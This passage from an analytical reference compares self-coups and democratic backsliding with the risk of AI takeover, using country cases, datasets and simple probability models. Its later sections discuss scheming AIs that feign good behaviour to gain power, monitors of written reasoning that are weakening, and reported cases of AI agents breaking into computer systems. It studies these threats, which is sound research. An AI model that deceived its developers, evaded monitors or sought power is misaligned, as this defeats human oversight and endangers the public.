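Defeating a leader doesn't by itself restore what the leader took apart. Kaufman lists twelve countries where a backsliding leader left office and compares their scores on V-Dem's liberal democracy index before the backsliding and in 2024. Only four had regained their earlier level: Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova. The Dominican Republic and Ecuador had started low, at 0.32 and 0.35.

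| Country | Before the episode | Year the leader left | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Ecuador | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Poland | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Poland had only had one year to recover by then, so its score is weak evidence of where it will end up. In South Korea and the United States, the defeated party returned to power at the next presidential election. Kaufman notes that society stayed deeply polarised in all three countries after the leader left office, which kept the defeated parties strong and left the new governments little room for error.

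In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr examined countries that had moved towards authoritarian rule and then turned back, and found that nearly 90 percent did not sustain the recovery for five years.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord, Fabio Angiolillo and colleagues, also has a 90 percent figure but seems to find the opposite. It identifies 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a period of democratic decline was closely followed by a linked period of democratisation. In 90 percent of U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it. Over the last 30 years, 73 percent of all episodes of decline turned into U-turns.

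The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Suppose a country's democracy score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, climbs back to 0.72, and four years later drops to 0.58. Nord and Angiolillo's study would count this as a full recovery, since democracy returned to its old level, but the country would fail a test that requires the recovery to last five years. Together, the findings show that countries can often repair the damage but that the repair may not last.

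A five-year test still has limits. A country that slips in its fourth year may remain far more democratic than it was under the old leader, as the country in the example does. Many of these countries were also fragile before they backslid, so poverty or weak states may explain some of the relapses better than anything the previous leader did. A fairer test would compare them with similar countries that had never backslid. Poland will not reach the five-year mark until late 2028, and Hungary will not reach it until 2031.

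## Whether sudden self-coups fail because everyone sees them

When a president sends soldiers to close parliament, the whole country hears about it within hours. If most open power grabs succeed because people don't recognise them, such seizures should usually fail. In *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, Lee contrasts South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 with the subtler democratic decline in most other recent cases.

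The test works better in one direction than the other. A sudden seizure shows people the whole of V, but it also crosses a bright line, which raises p. A failed self-coup therefore fits both the recognition view and the coordination view. A successful one is more informative, because people saw it, knew that everyone else had seen it, and still didn't stop it. That suggests they approved or had no means of resisting. (They may also have doubted that anyone else would take risks.)

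### How often they succeed

In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight existing datasets with original research and found 147 self-coups, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. To count, an event had to be sudden and illegal, and the leader had to take a direct part in it. Goldsmith found that researchers disagreed even about where and when self-coups had happened.

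Wikipedia's *Self-coup* gives a very similar figure of 148 attempts since 1946, with 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Its source is a Washington Post article by David Nakamura from 5 January 2021, not a dataset that readers could check. The figure may have come from the researchers behind Colpus, a dataset of coups, because two of them later gave a similar count for democracies. The 148 figure doesn't confirm Goldsmith's 147, which covers different years and probably a different set of events.

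Those two researchers, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, published their count in Asia Times in December 2024. It covers only leaders who came to power democratically. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, started with 943 coups of all kinds from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, recoded them, and kept 31. (The newest version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has 1,161 events, including plots that never got under way.) Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counted leaders who stayed, or tried to stay, beyond their original term.

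| Source | What it counts | Period | Events | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | Sudden, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 | Not stated |
| Wikipedia | Self-coup attempts, without a precise definition | 1946–2020 | 148 | Not stated |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | More than 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Illegal, coercive attacks on another branch of government | 1951–2021 | 31 | 18 of 21 in dictatorships, 4 of 9 in democracies |
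| Zhu | Leaders overstaying their terms, by legal or illegal means | 1945–2023 | 83, of which 30 in democracies | 77% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two success rates for democracies. If elected leaders succeeded 80 percent of the time, nine attempts would produce four or fewer successes only about 2 percent of the time. The two teams are probably counting different things. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the use or threat of force against a parliament or court. In the data that Chin and Wright describe, only a quarter of attempts involve an emergency declaration and about a fifth suspend or annul the constitution. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections are much more common. Their figure of more than 80 percent therefore mostly covers acts less blatant than using force against a parliament.

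The lower success rate for the most blatant acts fits the recognition view, although nine cases are very few. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the army determined which of the nine succeeded. It backed all the successes they describe, in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, and none of the failures except one in El Salvador. But soldiers also consider who is winning. In Ecuador in 2005, the army withdrew its support from President Lucio Gutiérrez only after Congress had voted to depose him, so his failure may have partly caused its decision.

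Dictatorships need separate treatment because their parliaments and courts often already obey the ruler. When a dictator closes a parliament that never opposed anything, hardly anyone has a reason to fight for it, so the 86 percent success rate of self-coups in dictatorships is little evidence about whether visibility makes self-coups fail.

Overstaying a term also differs from a sudden self-coup. The most common method in Zhu's data is changing the law to allow re-election, which usually takes months and a vote. President Alberto Fujimori's seizure of power in Peru in 1992 is the textbook self-coup, but Zhu counts only the 1993 constitution, which let him run again. Still, success varied by method. Leaders succeeded in all eight cases where they delayed or cancelled elections and in all seven where they declared themselves leader for life. All three who refused to accept an election defeat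 failed, according to the thesis's table, though its text gives one success in four cases.

Zhu concludes that a leader's control over the state matters more than how flagrant the violation is. That seems right as far as it goes, since a president who announces a lifelong presidency has usually beaten all serious rivals already. The total number of attempts is less certain, because Zhu's earlier draft listed 110 attempts and 87 successes, and the later version has 27 fewer attempts. The success rate barely changed.

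### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Five well-documented cases show more of what happened between the announcement and the outcome.

| Case | Time until the outcome was clear | Army | Legislature and courts | Leader's popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | About a day | Surrounded Congress | Legislators named a rival president, without effect | About 80% approval afterwards |
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Seven days | Went along, then withdrew support | Constitutional Court ruled against the president the same day | Weak, with a small party |
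| Tunisia, July 2021 | A few days | Blocked the way into parliament | Speaker could not get in; no constitutional court existed | Very high |
| Peru, December 2022 | About two hours | Refused to help | Congress removed the president | About 30% approval |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Six hours | Sent troops, who mostly held back | Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law | About 20% approval |

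The two Peruvian cases are the best comparison because the presidents did almost the same thing. Late on Sunday 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. His party held few seats, and Congress had resisted decrees giving him extraordinary powers against the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Tanks surrounded the Congress building that night. The heads of the armed forces declared their support, and soldiers occupied newsrooms and confined opposition leaders to their homes.

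Most Peruvians approved of the seizure. In polls taken in Lima over the following days, more than 70 percent supported closing Congress. Inflation had wiped out people's savings, the guerrillas were bombing the capital, and the old parties had a terrible reputation. The polls warrant some caution because soldiers had been in the newsrooms just before they were taken. But Fujimori's popularity lasted long after the soldiers left, and his allies won a majority in the November election for a new constituent congress, though several of the old parties boycotted the vote.

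Foreign governments did more than the Peruvian public to restrain Fujimori. The United States suspended most of its aid, and he promised the November election partly to satisfy the Organization of American States. In November, when he had governed without Congress for seven months, officers under a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, planned to overthrow him and restore the constitution, but the authorities discovered the plot and arrested them.

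On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo gave a speech that closely resembled Fujimori's. Congress was due to debate removing him that afternoon, for the third time in under 18 months, and his opponents weren't sure they had the 87 votes out of 130 they needed. Shortly before noon, Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a night curfew and governing by decree. His ministers began resigning within minutes. The armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support any breach of the constitution. Congress met early and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and his own police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy.

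Some legislators who might have kept Castillo in office that morning voted to remove him that afternoon, as we would expect after he crossed a bright line. Television showed the resignations one by one, so each official could see that the others were leaving. The general public had little to do with stopping him, since most people had no time to react before the attempt was over. Not all of them wanted to save Congress either, since only about one Peruvian in ten approved of it. In a poll later that month, more than four in ten approved of Castillo's attempt to dissolve it. Large protests followed, mostly against his removal, and around 50 people died. In November 2025, a court sentenced Castillo to more than eleven years in prison.

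Everyone recognised both seizures immediately, so recognition can't explain why Fujimori's succeeded in 1992 and Castillo's failed in 2022. Fujimori had the support of the army and the public, while Castillo had the support of neither. Fujimori's case fits the acceptance view well. In Castillo's case, the officials who could have carried out his orders abandoned him together, so it mainly shows quick coordination among people who had the means to resist.

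### Guatemala and Tunisia

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment, according to Pion-Berlin and colleagues. On 25 May 1993 he dissolved Congress and the highest courts and suspended parts of the constitution. Fujimori had done much the same in Peru a little over a year earlier. The Constitutional Court ruled the same day that Serrano's decree had no legal force. The human-rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, escaped from the police and publicly denounced Serrano.

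The army went along with Serrano at first, even though the seizure was known to be illegal. Over the following week, the electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote he wanted. The main business association, which seldom agreed with the unions, joined them in demanding a return to constitutional rule. The United States threatened Guatemala's trade privileges. Censors sat in the newsrooms, but the daily *Siglo Veintiuno* ("Twenty-First Century") let readers know what was happening by coming out as *Siglo Catorce* ("Fourteenth Century"). On 1 June the army withdrew its support and Serrano left office. Congress elected De León Carpio president four days later.

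Of the five cases, Guatemala probably supports the coordination view best. Very little new information about Serrano's decree came out between 25 May and 1 June, but each group learned a lot about the others. The threat to trade also mattered, because it gave business owners and officers their own reason to want Serrano gone. A popular president with the same enemies might have lasted longer.

President Kais Saied of Tunisia had that popularity. On the evening of 25 July 2021, after a day of protests over the pandemic and the economy, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days. Crowds came out to cheer. When the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, arrived at parliament before dawn, soldiers would not let him in. A poll that week found that 87 percent of Tunisians supported Saied's decisions. The main trade union federation, which was strong enough to organise a general strike,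 asked for guarantees and a time limit but did not oppose him.

The case also shows that a sudden act can be ambiguous. Opponents called Saied's suspension of parliament a coup, while supporters called it a correction. He relied on an article of the constitution that allowed emergency measures in the face of imminent danger. The same article required parliament to stay in session, so suspending it was very hard to defend. But the constitutional court that should have settled such disputes did not exist, because parliament had failed for years to agree on its members.

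Saied then extended the suspension in August, began ruling by decree in September, and dissolved parliament the following March. Voters approved a new constitution in a July 2022 referendum, with turnout of about 30%. Police arrested Ghannouchi in 2023. Acceptance explains the first night very well, but the low turnout a year later suggests that it had faded by the time opponents had few ways left to resist. In between, Saied was probably helped by doubt about his intentions, which is central to the closet-autocrat model. Some of the people who cheered in July 2021 wanted parliament suspended for only a month.

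### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea comes closest to what the recognition view predicts. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, and the decree that followed banned all political activity and put the media under military control. According to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, people could hardly believe what they were hearing but understood at once what it meant.

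They had history to help them. In May 1980, during the country's previous period of martial law, soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju. A film about the December 1979 military coup had sold some 13 million tickets in South Korea a year before Yoon's announcement, so people could safely assume that their neighbours knew the story too. The opposition's floor leader told parliament that "May 1980 saved December 2024", according to OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025). Some opposition politicians had also warned in late summer that Yoon's circle was considering martial law, but the government had dismissed this as a conspiracy theory.

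South Korea's constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demands it, so opponents knew they had to get to the Assembly and vote. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live from his car on the way there and asked citizens to come. Speaker Woo Won-shik had to climb a wall to get in. Thousands of people gathered outside while special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the building. Television stations ignored the decree and kept broadcasting, so people at home could watch others resist.

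At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it at around half past four. The motion needed 151 votes, so it could not have passed if 40 more members had failed to get into the building.

Researchers disagree about what saved the Assembly. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* says the soldiers' restraint was seemingly the only thing that prevented a complete takeover. The German research institute GIGA (2025) puts more weight on the speed and unity of the opposition and civil society. It also notes that Yoon had loyal commanders in place and that a better-organised attempt might have worked. Lee and Yang, in *South Korea shook a presidential power grab*, mention both the crowds and the soldiers' reluctance to attack them.

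The Constitutional Court later took much the same view as Lee and Yang. When its eight judges unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, they wrote that the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively. The special forces commander had testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and bring the legislators out, which Yoon denied. Officers have more reason to obey an order slowly when it means pushing through a crowd on live television, so the two explanations support each other.

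Recognizing the self-coup did not unite the politicians for long. Only 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's party took part in the vote against martial law. The first impeachment vote, on 7 December, failed because most of the party boycotted it. A week later, with 85 percent of the public disapproving of Yoon's actions in one poll, impeachment passed with 204 votes, four more than necessary. By January many conservatives had rallied to the party again, and in the June 2025 presidential election its candidate still got 41 percent of the vote, compared with 49 percent for the winner, Lee Jae-myung.

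The courts were much harsher than the voters. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison, mainly for obstructing his own arrest, and another panel gave former prime minister Han Duck-soo 23 years for his part in the insurrection. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty in the main case against Yoon. On 19 February the court found him guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. In mitigation, the judges noted that he did not seem to have planned the attempt meticulously and that most of it had failed. Yoon, who maintains he only meant to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction, appealed. The court also sentenced former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years.

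Quick recognition was probably necessary in South Korea, because if legislators had spent an hour working out what the announcement meant, they might have found the building sealed. But the president had also crossed a clear line, he was unpopular, and the soldiers were hesitant. The case fits the coordination and means explanations at least as well as the recognition view, and it can't show which of these conditions were necessary.

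### Leaders choose their moment

Chin and Wright assume that leaders attempt self-coups when they think they will win, and they find it very unusual that Yoon went ahead without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. If they are right, success rates are a poor measure of how much visibility matters, because leaders who expect the public to recognise and defeat a power grab will mostly not try.

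Some made-up numbers show how misleading the rates can be. Suppose that success is worth 2 to a leader and failure costs 3. If s is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

s × 2 > (1 − s) × 3

which means that s must be above 0.6. Now take 100 leaders whose chances of success with a well-disguised power grab are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forty of them have a chance above 0.6, so 40 try, and on average 80 percent of those succeed. Suppose that doing the same thing openly lowers everyone's chance by 0.3. Only ten leaders still have a chance above 0.6, and those ten succeed 65 percent of the time.

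In this example, visibility prevents three-quarters of the attempts, but the success rate of those still made is only 15 percentage points lower. Someone who looked only at the attempts that were made would conclude that visibility hardly matters.

The success rate also depends on how desperate leaders are. If a president expects to lose office anyway, failure might leave the president only a further 0.5 worse off, and an attempt is worthwhile whenever s is above 0.2. Fifty of the 100 leaders would then attempt an open self-coup, and only 45 percent of them would succeed, even though the public is no more observant than before. Serrano and Castillo both feared imminent removal, and Yoon faced an opposition-controlled parliament and investigations aimed at his wife. All three failed, while Fujimori and Saied were in less immediate danger and succeeded.

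This also fits Gretchen Helmke's argument that presidents are more likely to attempt a self-coup when the stakes are high and they cannot make a deal with the legislature, or wrongly believe they cannot. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that she leaves out the army, whose support can make any punishment by a court or parliament unenforceable.

Zhu tried to correct for a similar problem in ordinary coups. Plotters have attempted 491 coups since 1950, and about half succeeded. The attempts occurred in only about 4 percent of country-years, which suggests, given what happens to plotters who fail, that they choose their moment carefully. Zhu therefore used a statistical model with two linked equations, one for whether a coup is attempted and one for whether it succeeds. Such a model is most reliable when it includes a variable that affects whether plotters try but not whether they succeed. It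 is hard to think of one for self-coups, because the leader's popularity, the army's loyalty and the parliament's weakness all affect both.

Evidence of abandoned plans would help, and trials sometimes reveal it. After losing Brazil's 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro discussed a draft emergency decree with the heads of the armed forces. The army and air force commanders testified that they refused to take part, and Bolsonaro never issued the decree. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. He denies planning one. If the commanders had agreed, Brazil might now appear in the data as a successful self-coup. Many leaders have presumably sounded out a general, been discouraged and left no record.

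### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing two events in El Salvador partly avoids the selection problem, because the same popular president tried to coerce the other branches of government twice in 15 months. In February 2020, President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police and gave members a week to approve a security loan. He backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him, although he had the army's support. A year later, his party won two-thirds of the seats. On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber, and installed replacements that night.

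Foreign governments and human-rights groups immediately condemned both moves, and Bukele's approval was very high both times. He had the army's support in 2020 and still failed. The main change by the second move was that he controlled the legislature, which supports the explanation based on means. The comparison is imperfect because dismissing judges by a vote looks more lawful than bringing soldiers into the chamber, and some Salvadorans may have judged it less harshly for that reason.

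Pollsters usually ask whether people approve of a self-coup. They could also ask whether people think it was legal, whether they expect the leader to give the powers back, and how many of their neighbours they think would protest. In Tunisia in July 2021, the answers would have shown how many of the 87 percent understood that parliament might not return. If most did, their support for Saied was informed consent. If most expected parliament back in a month, that would strongly support the recognition view, even though the president announced the seizure on national television.

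Researchers could also compare towns that kept their broadcasts and telephone lines during a self-coup with similar towns that lost them. If people in both kinds of town knew about the seizure but protested only where they could see others protesting, lack of coordination would be the more likely obstacle. The comparison would work only if the government had not chosen which towns to cut off based on where it expected trouble.

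## Whether open power grabs weaken the claim that AI is harder to catch

Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on national television, and Maduro began a new term months after the opposition had posted proof that he had lost. The whole country knew, and both men kept power. Cases like these matter for an argument about AI that goes roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned AI can hide its aims and plans better than human conspirators can.
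2. Noticing a power grab is what stops it.
3. A misaligned AI is therefore more dangerous than human conspirators.

The first step is the claim of a concealment asymmetry, a difference in how well AI and humans can hide a power grab. The three-step version is this reference's reconstruction. People who write about AI takeover mostly argue for the first step and leave the second implicit, perhaps because it sounds too obvious to need defending.

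### Why an AI might hide better

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that agents seeking power often have reasons to deceive others about their motives. For an AI, those reasons would begin during training, when developers reward the behaviour they want and adjust the model to produce more of it. If a model had other aims and understood this process, it could behave well just to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. He argues that a very wide range of aims could lead a model to scheme, since power is useful for almost anything, whereas the aims that would make it perform well without scheming are much more specific.

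Developers who see an AI behave well are then much like voters in the closet-autocrat model, who can't tell the two kinds of leader apart. Voters eventually see how the leader uses the new powers, but developers may not get that evidence until the AI has powers worth abusing.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human evaluators, who have so far been able to spot and penalise signs of misalignment, may lose that ability once AI systems do work that people can't follow. Evaluators may then miss bad behaviour even when it isn't hidden.

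Human conspirators also need accomplices, who may give the plot away. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 36 percent. With five people, it would be about 90 percent. Outsiders learned what the Hungarian and Venezuelan governments were hiding partly because insiders such as Magyar and Aponte fell out with them. Copies of one AI model might do the work of the other 45 people and may be less likely to fall out, though nobody really knows how copies of a misaligned model would treat each other.

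AI systems have a weakness that human plotters lack, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A second program, called a monitor, can read this reasoning and block or flag anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because the reasoning may reveal intentions that the final answer hides. Tom Davidson argues more broadly in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that developers can monitor an AI's actions, and even its thinking, much more easily than anyone can monitor a person's. He admits that this may be hard with superhuman AI.

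That advantage is shrinking. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

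People do still catch AI systems misbehaving. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several cases that came to light in 2026, including a multi-day effort by OpenAI's internal agents to break into computer systems at the AI company Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Independent researchers discovered only months later that OpenAI agents had also attacked a software service called RubyGems in May. We can't tell from these incidents what share of misconduct people catch, because we don't know how many cases everyone missed. For the more advanced systems to come, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts are divided on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

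Human conspirators can use AI too, as a chief executive does in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Members of the project guess that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI is between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that no AI takes over first. The chief executive in the scenario has the same advantage as a misaligned AI, since neither needs the other 45 people. The asymmetry is therefore clearest when the human conspirators depend on many human helpers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) goes further and calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, but that claim concerns leaks, theft and sabotage inside an organisation, which are very different from seizing a country.

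### Whether noticing is enough

The second step of the argument could mean that a power grab rarely fails unless somebody notices it, or that it usually fails once somebody does. "More dangerous" follows from "hides better" only if something close to the second meaning is true. If people usually fail to stop the power grabs they notice, a human who acts in full view may succeed about as often as an AI that hides.

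Open human power grabs are good evidence against that second meaning. Cason and Mui's students saw every abuse but rarely resisted together unless they could talk. The first meaning has exceptions. A Polish voter who had never followed the court laws could vote against Law and Justice because of inflation, and so help stop a power grab without noticing it. A misaligned AI might also be stopped by accident, because developers replace models for ordinary commercial reasons and might retire one before it had done anything.

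*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to Chile's military coup of September 1973, in which an established system quickly lost control to a powerful group with different objectives. It adds that an AI takeover could be even harder to prevent if, like a covert human conspiracy, it came without warning signs. But Chileans had plenty of warning that a coup was possible. Part of a tank regiment had tried and failed to overthrow President Salvador Allende that June. Less than three months later, the leaders of all the armed services acted together, and Allende's supporters lacked the means to stop them despite knowing about the danger.

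The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or human review. The twenty households in the apartment building had no such safeguard. If a monitor detects a model trying to copy a password file, it can block the command within seconds, and nobody has to be brave or find allies first. So for small acts inside a company, noticing them may be nearly enough to stop them. The political record is more relevant to large decisions, such as whether to withdraw a model that a company or ministry depends on, because people have to agree on those and some of them have to give something up.

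One of the few direct comparisons between AI and human plotters makes them look more alike. In a footnote to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues contrast an AI's growing power with human-led coups. They suggest that the AI's gains might go undetected because they look natural and beneficial to observers, perhaps consisting of thousands of small, simultaneous changes to how organisations make decisions and pass on information. This would be unlike a coup with tanks outside Congress, but much like executive aggrandizement, only faster and in many more places at once.

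The informal notes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* also treat human and AI power as a spectrum rather than two separate things.

### Noticing multiplied by acting

The two parts fit into a simple formula, which is this reference's own, as are the numbers that follow:

chance of stopping a power grab = D × R

D is the chance that people notice the power grab, and R is the chance that they act effectively once they notice. If D is 0.5 and R is 0.3, they stop it 15 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.3). Raising D by ten percentage points increases that to 18 percent, while raising R by the same amount increases it to 20 percent.

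The ranking reverses when D is smaller than R. If D is 0.2 and R is 0.7, people stop the power grab 14 percent of the time. Ten more points of detection would raise that to 21 percent, but ten more points of response would raise it only to 16 percent. A gain in detection is multiplied by R and a gain in response is multiplied by D, so improving whichever is lower helps more.

That assumes a point of response takes the same effort as a point of detection. In the first example, improving response is the better choice only if a point of it takes less than 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 times, as much effort as a point of detection. Building a better monitor may well take less effort than making a parliament more courageous.

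The formula also shows why the plotter who hides better isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. The table compares a misaligned AI with an elected leader who acts openly, across three situations.

| Who attempts the power grab | Chance of noticing (D) | Chance of acting once noticed (R) | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader acting openly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Misaligned AI that meets the same response | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
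| Misaligned AI that almost nobody defends | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Misaligned AI that many people depend on | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

When R is the same for both, people stop the AI less often than the leader. The gap is only 0.15, because they usually fail to stop the leader too. If R were 0.9 for both, the gap would be 0.45, so hiding better makes less difference when people are worse at responding. If R for the AI is above 0.675, people stop the AI more often than the leader, even though they notice it less than half as often.

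The weakest part of the formula is that it treats D and R as separate, when R depends heavily on how early people notice. Suppose people notice 20 percent of attempted power grabs early, when they can stop 80 percent of them, and another 30 percent late, when they can stop 10 percent. They then stop 19 percent of all attempts. If a better monitor raises the share noticed early to 30 percent and lowers the share noticed late to 20 percent, people still notice half of all attempts but stop 26 percent.

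Concealment is worth taking seriously even when people respond poorly to power grabs they can see, because an AI only has to stay hidden until acting against it no longer helps. Incumbents benefit from delay too. In Hungary, people won court cases over judges' posts, but only after others had filled many of them.

A poor response can also make later misconduct harder to detect. If developers train away only the misconduct they catch, the model may end up misbehaving only where they aren't looking.

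### How elected leaders differ from AI systems

Elected leaders hold office legally and usually have millions of supporters. Officers who obey them can tell themselves that they are following the law, and opponents have to win over people who like the leaders' policies. A misaligned AI has won no election, and a developer that found it secretly working to gain control could usually withdraw it without a referendum or a two-thirds majority. R could therefore be much higher for an AI than it was for Orbán or Chávez.

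An AI could still gain defenders. The company that profits from it might doubt the evidence, and so might users who rely on it or a government that fears falling behind a rival. A capable AI might also offer some people a share of what it gains, as the ruler in Weingast's game does with group B. An AI that worked through an elected leader could act under the authority of the leader's office. So how far this difference raises R depends on how much people rely on the system before they discover the problem.

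It's also misleading to treat open power grabs as cases where people noticed everything, because elected leaders who act openly may still hide their intent. Suppose that people stop 27 percent of open power grabs. Someone who counts a power grab as noticed once the newspapers have reported it might put detection (D) at 0.9, which makes response (R) 0.3. Ten more points of detection would then raise the share stopped by 3 points, and ten more points of response would raise it by 9. But suppose that enough people recognise only half of these power grabs for what they are. D is then 0.5, and R has to be 0.54 to produce the same 27 percent. Ten more points of detection would now raise the share stopped by 5.4 points, slightly more than the 5 points from the same improvement in response.

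Whether open power grabs show that responding is the main problem thus depends partly on how much of the public's failure to act comes from not understanding what it sees. The surveys and experiments described earlier suggest that many people understand and still don't act, but we can't get a precise figure from them. Human leaders also hide their intent, which narrows the difference between humans and AI in how hard they are to catch.

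The historical record probably also understates the value of detecting plots, because plots that end early often leave no trace. Suppose investigators detect 60 secret plots while the plotters are still planning. Fifty of the groups quietly give up. The other ten go ahead anyway because they are unusually strong, and eight of them succeed. A historian who knows only about the plots that went ahead would find that detection stopped two out of ten, when it actually stopped 52 out of 60, or 87 percent.

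Secret plots can disappear from the record like this, but a constitutional amendment can't, since parliament has to publish it. A scheming AI would resemble a secret plotter much more than a prime minister with a parliamentary majority. The officers who planned to restore Peru's constitution in November 1992 had no legal authority to rely on, so they failed when the authorities discovered them. For such plotters, the second step of the argument is fairly plausible. Open power grabs count against it mainly when the plotter already has a recognised right to give orders.

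Voters may also get second chances that an AI takeover would not allow. If opponents have a 30 percent chance of removing an incumbent at each election, and one result doesn't affect the next, they have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four elections. Poles removed Law and Justice after eight years and Hungarians removed Fidesz after sixteen, so neither country had to respond well the first time. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the feared outcome of an AI takeover as humanity losing control of its future, or even becoming extinct, which would leave nobody able to try again.

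The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because human rulers can also take away second chances, as Maduro did in 2024. A ruler who no longer needed human soldiers or officials might do so more thoroughly.

### Whether the hidden plot is the more dangerous one

The danger also depends on how often somebody tries to seize power and how much harm success would do. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that AI models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. Suppose that ten of every 100 earlier models would attempt a power grab and people would stop half of them, leaving five successes. If only four of every 100 later models would attempt one, but people would stop just a fifth of those, about three would succeed. The later models would be less dangerous overall despite being harder to catch. If ten had still attempted it, eight would have succeeded.

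Nobody knows how often AI systems would attempt a takeover. In a 2023 survey cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That estimate is only about whether such systems will exist, so it leaves open how many would attempt a takeover and how soon.

Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would do more harm than an AI takeover. He argues that developers train today's models to be kind and honest, whereas a person who would seize the whole world is probably unusually ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic. He concedes that if an AI did take over, its training would have at least partly failed, and that people know much less about the range of values an AI might have than about the range among humans. His optimism about AI also rests partly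 on current training methods, which he expects to make up a smaller share of the training of future systems.

*Misalignment or misuse?* presents the two dangers as a dilemma. A misaligned AI might disempower humanity, but one that faithfully obeyed its owners would give them so much power that probably no human could be trusted with it. If so, making AI easier to control reduces one danger and may increase the other. The third step of the argument also depends on which outcome would be worse, and that can't be determined from how well either plotter can hide.

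Nobody seems to have tested the concealment asymmetry against the record of open power grabs, so the conclusion here is this reference's own. A limited version of the asymmetry holds. If a misaligned AI and a group of people are equally likely to try, would do equal harm and would meet the same response once noticed, the one that hides better is more likely to succeed. The advantage is largest when hiding delays discovery until people can no longer do much about it, and when no later election can correct the mistake.

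The claim fails unless it is qualified, because better hiding alone doesn't make an AI more dangerous than human conspirators. An elected leader acting openly may be harder to stop than a hidden AI with no defenders, and a hidden AI that half the economy depends on may be harder to stop than either.

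## Who would have to act once an AI power grab was noticed

Whether people stop a power grab they have noticed depends partly on how many of them have to agree to act. A company can withdraw its own model without asking anyone. If several companies are building similar models, one withdrawal may achieve little, so rivals and governments have to agree to hold back too. And if people use AI to seize a country, the public has to resist them, perhaps without help from the soldiers and officials who might once have refused orders.

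Several warnings about AI became public in 2026. How companies and governments reacted is only limited evidence of how they would respond to an attempted takeover, because none of the warnings concerned one. People may well react faster to an attack than to a bad test result.

### One company and its own model

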